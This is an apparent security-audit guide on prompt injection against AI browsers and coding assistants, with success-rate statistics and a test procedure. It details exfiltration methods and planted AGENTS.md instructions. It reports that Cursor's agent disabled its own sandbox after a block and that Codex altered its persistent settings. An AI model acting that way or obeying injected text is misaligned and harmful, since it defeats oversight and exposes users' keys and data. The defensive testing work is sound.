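An auditor can also test the same-origin policy, which keeps one site from reading another's contents. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes a hostile page that embeds a sensitive one. The agent summarises both pages and types the summary into the hostile page's form, which then submits itself. In the reverse attack, a hostile advert can take data from the page around it. Trail of Bits compares such flaws in AI browsers to attacks that web developers spent years learning to prevent.

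### Cursor and Copilot trusted what the page supplied

Cursor's browser let any web page put content into the box where the developer writes to the agent. Forever's page showed a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer only had to press Enter. In the test, this opened the Calculator app. The attack depended on the model and did not work every time.

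Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. Weizman says his team has seen agents do this in other research. A sandbox that the agent can switch off is not an enforced limit, and neither were the proxy settings in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which code could remove. Testers should keep recording after the first blocked attempt and note whether the sandbox was on for each command. They should also check whether approval for a command inside the sandbox carries over to a retry outside it, as it apparently did here.

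Cursor's cloud version had a similar flaw earlier. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613*, a web page could connect without authentication to a service that controlled the agent, then run code and reach the session's files and credentials. Cursor fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026 by requiring authentication. An auditor therefore needs to list both the functions that the app adds to web pages and the local services that a page can contact.

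In GitHub Copilot, the app accepted whatever address a page reported for itself, as long as the text looked like a web address. Forever displayed a fake sign-in form under the address `github.com/login`. The agent's list of open tabs repeated the false address, so asking the agent where the page came from would not have exposed the trick. A tester can have a page report a false address, then compare the address bar and the agent's tab list with the server's log.

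### Why a folder limit has to cover every request

The attack on Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop used a project that looked like a dull financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set up the project by following its README, the instruction file that comes with most projects. The assistant then offered a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicked it. The click was a weak safeguard because the developer already trusted the assistant that provided the link.

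The page read files from across the disk and sent them to an outside server. On Forever's machine, these included SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other computers, and access tokens for npm. macOS writes a hidden index into each folder the user has opened in Finder, and the page used these indexes to map the disk, so the attacker didn't have to guess where the files were.

Codex didn't limit which folders a local page could read. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a local page to its own project folder, but they checked only requests from the page itself. A page can also start a web worker, a background script that makes its own file requests, and neither product checked those.

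A limit like this is incomplete because it depends on which part of the page makes the request. The file is just as private whether the page or its worker reads it. The check would be better placed in the code that opens files, since every request has to pass through it. The vendor could also have the operating system restrict the whole built-in browser to the project folder, which would cover background scripts even if the developers had forgotten about them.

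The way an app loads a page can create the same kind of gap. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* describes a flaw that Noma Security found in Claude Code Desktop, whose preview panel automatically displayed HTML files that the assistant read or edited. For files smaller than 256 KB, a content security policy stopped scripts from running. The app loaded larger files by a different method, and neither the policy nor the filter on local files worked for them. A tester who used only a small sample page would have missed the flaw. Anthropic fixed it in August 2026.

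A project can also contain symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, including ones outside the project. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports on an attack in which the security firm Wiz gave such a link a harmless name and pointed it at a sensitive file elsewhere on the disk. When the assistant edited the link, it changed the sensitive file. As with Comet's redirects, an effective check has to follow the link to its destination before allowing the request.

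To test a folder limit, an auditor puts one canary file inside the project and another outside it. A test page then tries to read both, directly and through a worker, an embedded frame and a symbolic link, and sends whatever it gets to the auditor's server. The inside canary should arrive, which shows that the test works. If the outside one arrives too, the limit has failed. The auditor repeats the test with a small and a large page, opening each by a click and through any automatic preview.

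Codex also shows why testing the sandbox alone isn't enough. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that, by default, commands may read files across most of the disk, because compilers and other tools need them. The sandbox prevents uploads by blocking the commands' network access. The page in Forever's test bypassed this protection because it could read files and send them out itself. Even after a fix, a command might copy a secret into a page in the project, and the browser might send it out when it displayed the page. A tester can check for this leak with a canary as well.

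Until there is a fix, Weizman advises teams that use Codex or VS Code to list their trusted projects and check every HTML file in them. Cornelißen suggests opening local pages in an ordinary browser, which restricts those pages much more.

### Local files as an input channel

In most of the earlier cases, the hostile text came from a web page or an email. People may be less suspicious of a file on their own disk, but a stranger may have written that too. Developers often copy other people's projects, and a website can put a file on the computer directly.

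Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file named AGENTS.md that Forever found on a customer's computer. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents standing instructions for a project. A website can save one to the Downloads folder without a click or permission, although nobody knew how this one got onto the computer. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but a plain text file triggers no such request.

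The file told Codex to install a malicious software package. Codex complied in more than 90 percent of attempts in Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless substitute. Codex refused a short request to install a package, but the file was long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. Codex also changed its own settings. Like a planted memory, this change remained after the file was gone, so every later session on the computer ran the attacker's command, whichever project the developer opened.

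Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it that presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network. In about half of their tests, Claude Code made the change and sent its traffic, including a token that let them take over the user's account, to their server.

A threat model for a coding assistant should therefore list every file that the agent reads without being asked. To test the Downloads folder, an auditor downloads an instruction file into it from a web page. The file contains a harmless instruction to end each reply with a canary. The auditor then opens the agent in that folder, gives it an unrelated task and checks its replies for the canary. The auditor also compares the agent's settings before and after the test to see whether they changed.

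### Does trusting a folder count as consent?

Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because of Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks the developer whether to trust a project folder. In their view, a developer who says yes has accepted the risk.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for not taking responsibility for everything a trusted project can do. Trusting a project usually means letting its code run, and a program with the developer's full permissions can read the disk without a browser. A malicious page may then give the attacker nothing new. If vendors were responsible, any harmful program a developer chose to run would count as a flaw in the editor. Anthropic made a similar argument about Wiz's attack, calling the scenario "outside our threat model" because the developer had trusted the folder and then approved the edit.

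Weizman replies that an assistant is unusable in a project the developer hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He concludes that the prompt gives users "zero protection". He doesn't say how many people refuse, but the design of these prompts supports him. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) covers a study by the security firm Adversa AI, in which the trust prompts of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all defaulted to "yes". An earlier prompt in Claude Code warned that the project could run code through helper programs. It also let the developer trust the folder with those programs switched off. The newer prompt asks only whether the developer created or trusts the project.

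Even a developer who reads the prompt carefully may not know what they are accepting. In Wiz's test, Claude Code identified the sensitive file that the edit would change, but the approval box showed only the harmless-looking link. Anthropic says it added a warning about such links before Wiz reported the problem. A developer may also have trusted a folder before a hostile file arrived in it. Codex, for example, follows an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder once the developer has worked there.

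The folder limits are the best reason to count Forever's findings as vulnerabilities. VS Code and Claude Desktop still tried to confine a local page to its project after the developer had trusted that project, which is why the attack needed a web worker. The limit would have no purpose if trust were meant to cover the whole disk. A user who agrees to trust one folder has little reason to expect a page in it to read all the others, even if the vendors could call the limit an extra precaution rather than a promise.

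An auditor can clarify such a dispute by running the attack in both a trusted and an untrusted folder. If the attack works in both, the vendor can't rely on the prompt as a defence. If it works only in the trusted folder, the prompt blocks something, and the auditor can compare the prompt's wording with what the page could read.

### When vendors classify similar flaws differently

Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed on 24 July, one day after Forever filed the report that Anthropic declined. Cornelißen describes the two reports as equivalent. Noma's was probably the one about SneakPeek, although this is not stated in any published account. If it was, Anthropic may have treated it differently because the preview opened without a click. But both attacks began with a hostile project that the developer had chosen to open, so the argument that the developer consented would seem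 to apply equally to both. Anthropic had also reversed its rejection of Rehberger's report on the Files API, while his report on Opus 4.7's memory stayed closed as a safety issue.

Vendors sometimes accept a flaw even when the attack depends on a mistake by the victim. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) describes an earlier attack by Weizman on assistants in ordinary browsers, which worked only if the victim installed a malicious extension. Google paid him $7,000 and fixed the flaw in Chrome, Microsoft fixed a related one in Edge, and both flaws received CVE numbers. By contrast, when the security firm LayerX reported that any installed extension could read a developer's stored keys in Cursor, Cursor replied that users were responsible for defining trust boundaries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension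 Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026).

Where the attack starts may explain some of these differences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* reports that Microsoft quietly fixed a file-reading flaw in Live Preview, an extension for VS Code, in September 2025. That attack came from an outside website, which the developer had never agreed to trust. Microsoft could therefore fix that flaw and decline Forever's report without contradicting itself.

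These decisions also affect the public record. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools* (2025) describes one method of leaking files that received a CVE number in Cursor but not in GitHub Copilot. Anthropic responded to it in Claude Code with a security warning. The Live Preview flaw also has no CVE number, and Cursor fixed its built-in browser without publishing an advisory. In November 2026, researchers at NebuSec disclosed flaws in Meta's Muse assistant that had exposed stored memories. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that Meta had patched them before the disclosure.

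A customer who compares products by CVE count is partly comparing how the vendors define a vulnerability. An audit report can avoid this problem by describing what the user had to approve and what the attacker obtained, and recording the vendor's classification separately.

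## Measuring how often injected instructions succeed

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish attack success rates for many of their models. These rates seem fairer than CVE counts for comparing assistants, but they depend heavily on who wrote the attacks and how many attempts the attackers had. The two companies' published rates for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, range from 0.05 to 52 percent.

### An attacker model for Atlas

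Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automated it for the Atlas browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. OpenAI chose this method because the harmful tasks it worries about, such as sending an email or moving money, take many steps, and whether an injection worked is clear only at the end.

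Before finalizing a draft, the attacker can send it to a simulator, which predicts how the Atlas agent would respond and returns the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker revises the draft and repeats this several times. This feedback gives it more information about why a draft failed than a pass or fail result would. An outside attacker would have less information, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

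OpenAI says that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that neither human red-teamers nor outside researchers had reported. In the published example, the attacker placed an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

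A link check would not have helped, because no private data went to the attacker. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, which would have given the user a chance to stop the letter. OpenAI doesn't say whether confirmation was active in the demonstration.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks it had found, a process called adversarial training, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model but didn't say which ones. The post gives no success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

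By July 2026 OpenAI had a stronger and more general attacker. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes this model, which OpenAI trained alongside the models it attacked. GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defending models earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. As the defending models improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as a banner on a web page, and what counted as a success.

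OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the scenarios, while the human red-teamers did so in 13 percent. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side had, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because a program can keep trying.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. This is some evidence that attacks developed in a simulator can work on a live product.

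### One model, five success rates

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6 and then used GPT-Red to measure how well the training had worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results, shown in the first two rows of the table. The other rows come from tests of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with other attacks.

| Test | Published by | Attack success rate |
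|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks | OpenAI | 0.05 percent, averaged over attempts |
| GPT-Red's indirect attacks | OpenAI | 3.77 percent, averaged over attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Anthropic | 20.0 percent within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark | OpenAI | 27.0 percent within 15 attempts |
| Message board with planted instructions | OpenAI | 52 percent |

The 0.05 percent figure comes from direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. An audit of a browsing feature should disregard it, because most of the attacks on Comet, ChatGPT and Copilot used indirect injection, as did the other tests.

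Gray Swan, a security firm, collects injection attacks through competitions it calls arenas. Its benchmark measures the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours it tests. This rate rises with every extra attempt, though the average success rate per attempt may not. The benchmark is the closest thing to an independent measurement that both companies report, although each publishes its own results.

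The 20.0 percent figure comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The 27.0 percent figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests that OpenAI published at release. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks or settings. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures may reflect later versions of older models.

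The message board came from OpenAI's research on how agents communicate with each other. The agent had a browsing task and could reach a simulated board containing instructions, such as to disclose private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52 percent figure is a poor estimate of what happens on an ordinary website. GPT-6 Astra followed none of the instructions.

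The ranking of models can change between tests. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol, with rates of 3.32 and 2.94 percent. Anthropic found both less robust than Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark.

The success rate also depends on the user's request. In the attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of OpenAI's tests, the user asked the agent to "read and check every source" about a new employee process. OpenAI advises Atlas users against such broad requests because they make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. Testers should therefore report the exact request along with the success rate.

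### The newest models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks in internal tests with GPT-Red, compared with 96.23 percent for Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of 18. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the card reports that the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, a factor of only about three.

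The difference in how the two tests count attempts explains little of this gap. If the 15 attempts were independent, rates of 27.0 and 8.5 percent would correspond to about 2.1 and 0.6 percent per attempt, which is still less than a fourfold improvement. The gap more likely arose because OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers like GPT-Red, so the model had learned to resist that kind of attack in particular. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from another source and probably better indicate how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

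Those attacks came from arenas that ran up to April 2026, five months before Astra's release, so probably no one had revised them against Astra. Adaptive attacks might succeed more often, as they did in Chen and colleagues' browser-agent tests.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Anthropic's latest large model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a similar or better result on every injection test, and says that the tests of coding and computer use agents left out the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products. In those agent tests, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. A model can therefore become more resistant to injected instructions while refusing fewer harmful requests from its user.

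Anthropic reported that, among its tests of agents, Opus 5 had improved most in resisting injection. The next table compares its results with those of GPT-6 Astra and the older Opus 4.6. The browser result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
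| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, safeguards on | Up to 15 | 8.5 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8 percent |
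| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, no safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, safeguards on | Up to 200 | 57.1 percent |

Claude Opus 5 appears to resist Gray Swan's attacks better than GPT-6 Astra, but their results come from different publications, which report different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Anthropic's version of the test was easier by the same proportion for every model, Astra would have scored about 6.3 percent on it, still behind Opus 5.

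How often injections succeed against Opus 4.6 depends heavily on the setting. None succeeded in the coding test, but a single attempt succeeded more than one time in six when the model controlled a computer through its screen. A company that quoted only the coding result for a browser agent would mislead its customers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer and cheaper model, showed the same weakness. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that most of Haiku's remaining vulnerability on the Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use. In Anthropic's own tests with adaptive attackers, Haiku largely matched the company's best models. Anthropic ran those tests with and without its injection detectors, so readers can distinguish the model's own resistance from the protection the detectors add.

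An earlier browser test shows why that separation is useful. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0 percent of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's existing safeguards lowered this only to 7.6 percent, but a new set lowered it to 1.4 percent. With the new safeguards, 1.9 percent of attacks succeeded against the weaker Sonnet 4.5, far fewer than against Opus 4.5 without them.

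### What a small number of runs can establish

Most outside researchers can't run thousands of attempts. In Rehberger's test of Opus 4.7's memory, for example, the injected instructions succeeded in five of ten runs. The observed rate is 50 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could easily be well above or below that.

A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If many testers repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's method, which works fairly well for small samples, gives the limits as

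(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 10, the interval runs from about 24 to 76 percent. Fifty successes in 100 runs would narrow it to between 40 and 60 percent. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many runs.

Small samples are particularly misleading when a tester checks a repair. Suppose an attack worked in five of ten runs before an update and in two of ten afterwards. Given seven successes in 20 runs, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 35 percent of the time even if the update had changed nothing. A fall from five successes to none would be much better evidence that the repair worked, since a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

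An injected instruction that fails in all ten runs may still succeed in others. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. The approximation is good from about 30 runs. For ten runs it gives 30 percent, while the exact limit is 26 percent.

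The rule gives an upper limit of about 2.3 percent for the injection success rate in Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios. The result is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to support The Decoder's suggestion that the model may have "solved" browser-based injection. For the ChatGPT product, which had no successful injections in 48 trials in *The Framing Gap*, the limit is about 6 percent.

These limits account only for chance. They are valid only if the test's attacks are a fair sample of the attacks the product will face, and no formula can correct for attacks that have not been invented yet.

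### Repeated attempts and why independence fails

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each injection attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A low success rate per attempt can therefore give poor protection against a persistent attacker.

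Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Real attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for three numbers of attempts, and the formula, which assumes independence, predicts the later results badly.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
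|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 percent | 4.7 percent |
| 10 | 33.6 percent | 38 percent |
| 100 | 63.0 percent | 99 percent |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. When scenarios differ in difficulty, the measured success rate rises more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts. For example, if an attack always works in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine, the success rate is 10 percent after one attempt and still 10 percent after a hundred.

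An adaptive attacker shifts the curve the other way, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Radware's ShadowLeak email failed repeatedly and then worked every time, which nobody could have calculated from the early failures. The formula is therefore a rough guide, and testers should measure the success rate at each number of attempts they care about.

Dependence between attempts also makes large tests less informative than they look. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts against Claude covered only 72 scenarios. If all 720 were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.4 percent. If repeats of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4 percent. The appropriate limit is probably between the two.

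Statisticians estimate the effective size of such a sample as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Anthropic's browser test used up to about 3,200 attempts for each result, with 100 per environment. If *ρ* were only 0.1, these would be equivalent to about 294 independent attempts. Adding new scenarios is usually a better use of a tester's time than repeating old ones.

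An attacker with many possible victims may need to try each one only once. If 10,000 people's assistants read the same hostile email and the attack works 0.2 percent of the time, the attacker can expect about 20 successes. That average holds even if the outcomes are correlated, but correlation makes the actual number vary more, because an email that succeeds against one copy of a model is likely to succeed against many others.

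### Measuring leaks at the network

All these rates depend on what the tester counts as a success. *Silent Egress* (February 2026), a study by four researchers at eBay, counted an attack as successful if a request reached the attacker's server, whatever the agent's answer contained. The researchers built a local agent that ran on one small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and automatically previewed any web page the user mentioned. The agent's context contained a made-up secret, and the user always asked for a summary of the page.

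The researchers put the injection in one of four places: the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the injection asked it to send the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. A request reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 percent. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, no request reached the server.

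Control runs like these matter because agents can also leak data by mistake. In OpenAI's tests of workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-6 Astra improperly disclosed data in 4.3 percent of cases. Without control runs, a tester might attribute such an error to an injection.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to notice. At least one request reached the server in 99 percent of the runs that sent the secret whole and in 77 percent of those that split it. The study's 73 percent reduction refers only to the share of first requests that contained recognisable sensitive data, which fell from 96.7 to 26.3 percent.

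The 73 percent figure for the first request may be unreliable. For split secrets, the researchers also report that sensitive data appeared in at least one of the first three requests 15.8 percent of the time. By their own definition, this figure can't be lower than the one for the first request alone, so at least one of the two must be wrong or measure something else. They also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrived, but give no value for it, so the study doesn't show how often an attacker would have recovered the whole secret.

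The researchers then compared defences, using an injection in the page's body and 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7 percent | 66.7 percent |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7 percent | 56.7 percent |
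| List of allowed domains | 100 percent | 0 percent |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3 percent | 0 percent |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3 percent | 0 percent |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 percent | 0 percent |

The defences in the prompt clearly weren't enough. The 95 percent interval for how often injected instructions succeeded was about 49 to 81 percent with the warning alone, and about 39 to 73 percent with the warning and tags. These intervals overlap so much that the study provides no good evidence that the tags helped.

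The list of allowed domains had the strongest result. The agent tried to send data in every run, and the software blocked every request. This is more dependable than a zero success rate that relies on a model's behavior, because the software will block the same domain however often the attacker tries. But the researchers deliberately used a domain that was obviously not on the list. They acknowledge that attackers could bypass the list through open redirects on trusted sites, as Tenable had shown with Bing links in ChatGPT.

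The filters' results are less convincing. The filter for suspicious addresses looked for words such as "collect" in the path, and the study's sample attack had that word in its path. An attacker could choose a different word. The filter for random-looking text never blocked anything, because the agent made no attempt to send data in those runs. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such text when the filter was on, but they describe no way for the model to know about the filter. A filter that acts after the model has written a request shouldn't change how often the model writes one, so some other difference between the runs probably explains the lack of attempts.

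The researchers also tested these defences only against a secret sent in one piece. The last filter ignores any value of ten characters or fewer, so it would have let their own four-character pieces through.

The 88 percent rate applies to an agent that the researchers made easy to attack by giving it a minimal system prompt and leaving the secret in plain view. They argue that more capable models might be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The 2026 results for Claude and GPT models give little support to that argument, since developers have trained those models specifically to ignore instructions from outside content.

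## What the cases share, and an audit procedure drawn from them

The table compares the eight cases. The last column gives the latest repair that the vendor or an outside researcher has described.

| Case | Input channel | Data at risk | Control tested | Why it failed | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Web page the user wanted summarised | Gmail messages | The model's resistance to instructions on a page | The assistant followed the page and had the user's logins | Injection classifier and more confirmation prompts, with no published retest |
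| ChatGPT's `url_safe` | Web pages, files, pasted text and prompt links | Chats and memories | Link check on images and links | Trusted sites forwarded visitors or shared their logs, and some apps had no check | Stricter check, and a new version of the Mac app |
| ChatGPT after ShadowLeak | Emails and a shared file | Mailbox contents | Rule against altering addresses | The model could spell out data by choosing among prepared addresses | Rule that the exact address must be in a public index |
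| Claude's web fetch and past chats | Web pages, documents and prompt links | Memory summary and old conversations | Provenance rule, and a list of allowed hosts | Pages could approve their own links, and an allowed host took files for any account | Claude stopped following links on fetched pages, and Cowork now limits uploads to the user's account |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails and prompt links | Company email and files | Injection classifier, content security policy, output cleaning and sandbox | Permitted services fetched outside addresses, cleaning came too late, and code could remove the network limit | Microsoft's patches, mostly without a public explanation |
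| Claude's memory tool | Picture | The accuracy of what Claude remembers | Rules on what the model may store | The rules covered commands but not false facts | None confirmed |
| Browsers in coding assistants | Project files and web pages | Files and keys on the developer's computer | Three rules from ordinary browsers | Folder limits missed background scripts, and apps trusted what a page supplied | Patches for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, none for Codex or VS Code by 30 October 2026 |
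| ChatGPT Atlas | Email | Control of the user's accounts | The model's resistance to instructions in an email | The agent followed the email | Retrained model and unspecified safeguards |

Many of the software controls worked as written but didn't cover a later request, such as Bing's redirect, the Microsoft server's fetch for Copilot, or a background script's file requests in VS Code. A tester can find this kind of gap by following the data to the last program that handles it and asking whether anything checks it there.

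Other controls relied on something an outsider could supply, such as the links on Paul's page, the API key in Luz's prompt or the address a page reported to GitHub Copilot. For each approval, the tester should record who can create the thing the control checks for.

### Where the cases differ

Trail of Bits worked with Perplexity's engineers, and OpenAI's attacker model could read the Atlas agent's reasoning. The other researchers in the table worked from outside. They could prove that data had left a product when it arrived on a server they controlled. When nothing arrived, they often couldn't tell whether a control had blocked the request or the model had never made it. Despite their better access, neither Trail of Bits nor OpenAI reported how well the fixes to Comet and Atlas worked.

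In Comet and Atlas, the model's judgement was the main control that failed. Claude's memory rules also depended on the model, since they were instructions for it to follow. Most of the other failures were in ordinary software, which makes them easier to prove. One request in a server log is enough to show that a link check can be bypassed, and repeating the test will usually give the same result. After a successful injection, the tester still needs to measure how often the model fails, because one success shows only that it can.

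The fixes also affected users differently. Anthropic stopped Claude from following links, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode disables live browsing. Cowork kept its uploads but restricted where they could go. A tester can quickly confirm that a function is gone, but has to try more cases when it is only restricted. In both situations, the retest should include ordinary tasks. *AI security testing*, from the AI Exchange of the software security nonprofit OWASP, calls this positive testing. It checks that the product still handles harmless input correctly and that its detectors don't raise too many false alarms.

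### The procedure

1. List every input channel, the data within reach and every outbound route.
2. Write each safety claim as a statement that a test could show to be false.
3. Test the control directly, as if an injection had already misled the model.
4. Test the whole product with injected content.
5. Repeat the tests in every app, and watch for requests from background services.
6. Run each test enough times to estimate a rate.
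7. After a fix, repeat the original test and then try variants.

The list of input channels has to include text the product loads by itself, such as the titles and descriptions in link previews. *Silent Egress* calls an attack through such text "implicit prompt injection" because the user neither requested nor saw the text.

The direct test comes before the injections because, if the model resists an injection, the software behind it goes untested. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending crafted tool calls to the software that controls access without going through the model. It warns that a control that exists only in the system prompt can't be enforced against injection. An outside tester usually can't reach that software and has to ask the assistant openly to make the forbidden request. If the assistant declines, the tester still doesn't know whether the software would have blocked the request.

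TechFeed reports that Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros, who lead OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, advise designers, much as David C does, to build the surrounding software so that it limits the damage when someone fools the model.

Direct tests of individual controls can't replace tests of the whole product, because two controls that each pass alone may still leak data when combined, as Tenable showed with ChatGPT.

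### An invented assistant

Larch is a fictional assistant for small companies. It can fetch web pages, save facts about its user and post in the company's messaging app, where customers can join some channels as guests. It has a web app and a phone app. The vendor has hired a tester, who uses two test accounts and a server on a domain they own. The server records page requests and DNS lookups.

Text from strangers can reach Larch through a fetched page or a guest's message. Either could also create a memory, which is a third way in because it reaches the model later. Data can leave in an address Larch fetches or a message it posts. Three ways in and two ways out make six paths, so testing each path in both apps takes 12 tests. An auditor could easily overlook the path that starts with a guest's message on Monday, passes through memory and ends with a web request on Thursday.

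The data the assistant can reach includes the current chat, the saved facts and every channel the user has joined. The tester puts a different canary string in each place to tell where a leaked string came from.

The vendor's website says that Larch "browses safely". No test could show that to be false, so the tester and the vendor agree on three narrower statements about the default settings:

- **Fetching:** Larch requests an address only if the user typed that exact address in the current chat or Larch's search tool returned it. The rule applies to every address in a chain of redirects.
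- **Memory:** Larch saves nothing from a web page or another person's message until the user approves the entry.
- **Messaging:** No software requests an address in a message that Larch posted until a person clicks it.

To check the fetching statement, the tester first types the address of a page on their own server and confirms that Larch's request reaches it. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them, since otherwise a control that never worked looks the same as one that an attack defeated. The tester then sends the fetch service addresses that break the rule, each containing its own canary. These include a new path on the same site, a new subdomain, a shortened copy of the typed address, a link from a fetched page and a redirect to an address that nobody approved. Finally, the tester asks Larch to summarise pages that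 contain an injected instruction to add a canary from memory to an address.

For the memory statement, the tester gives Larch a fact as the user, approves it and checks that it appears in the list of saved facts. They then send a request directly to the memory service to store an entry without approval, which the service should reject. To test the whole product, they put invented facts about the user's preferred meeting room in a web page and a guest's message. One version tells Larch to remember the room, and the other only states it. The tester approves nothing and compares the saved facts immediately and again after Larch's nightly summary, then asks about meeting rooms in a new chat.

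The tester should also check what happens when Larch asks for many approvals in a row. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether urgency, confusion or approval fatigue can defeat human oversight that works under normal conditions. This test requires volunteers who don't know which entries are false, because the tester would recognise the false ones.

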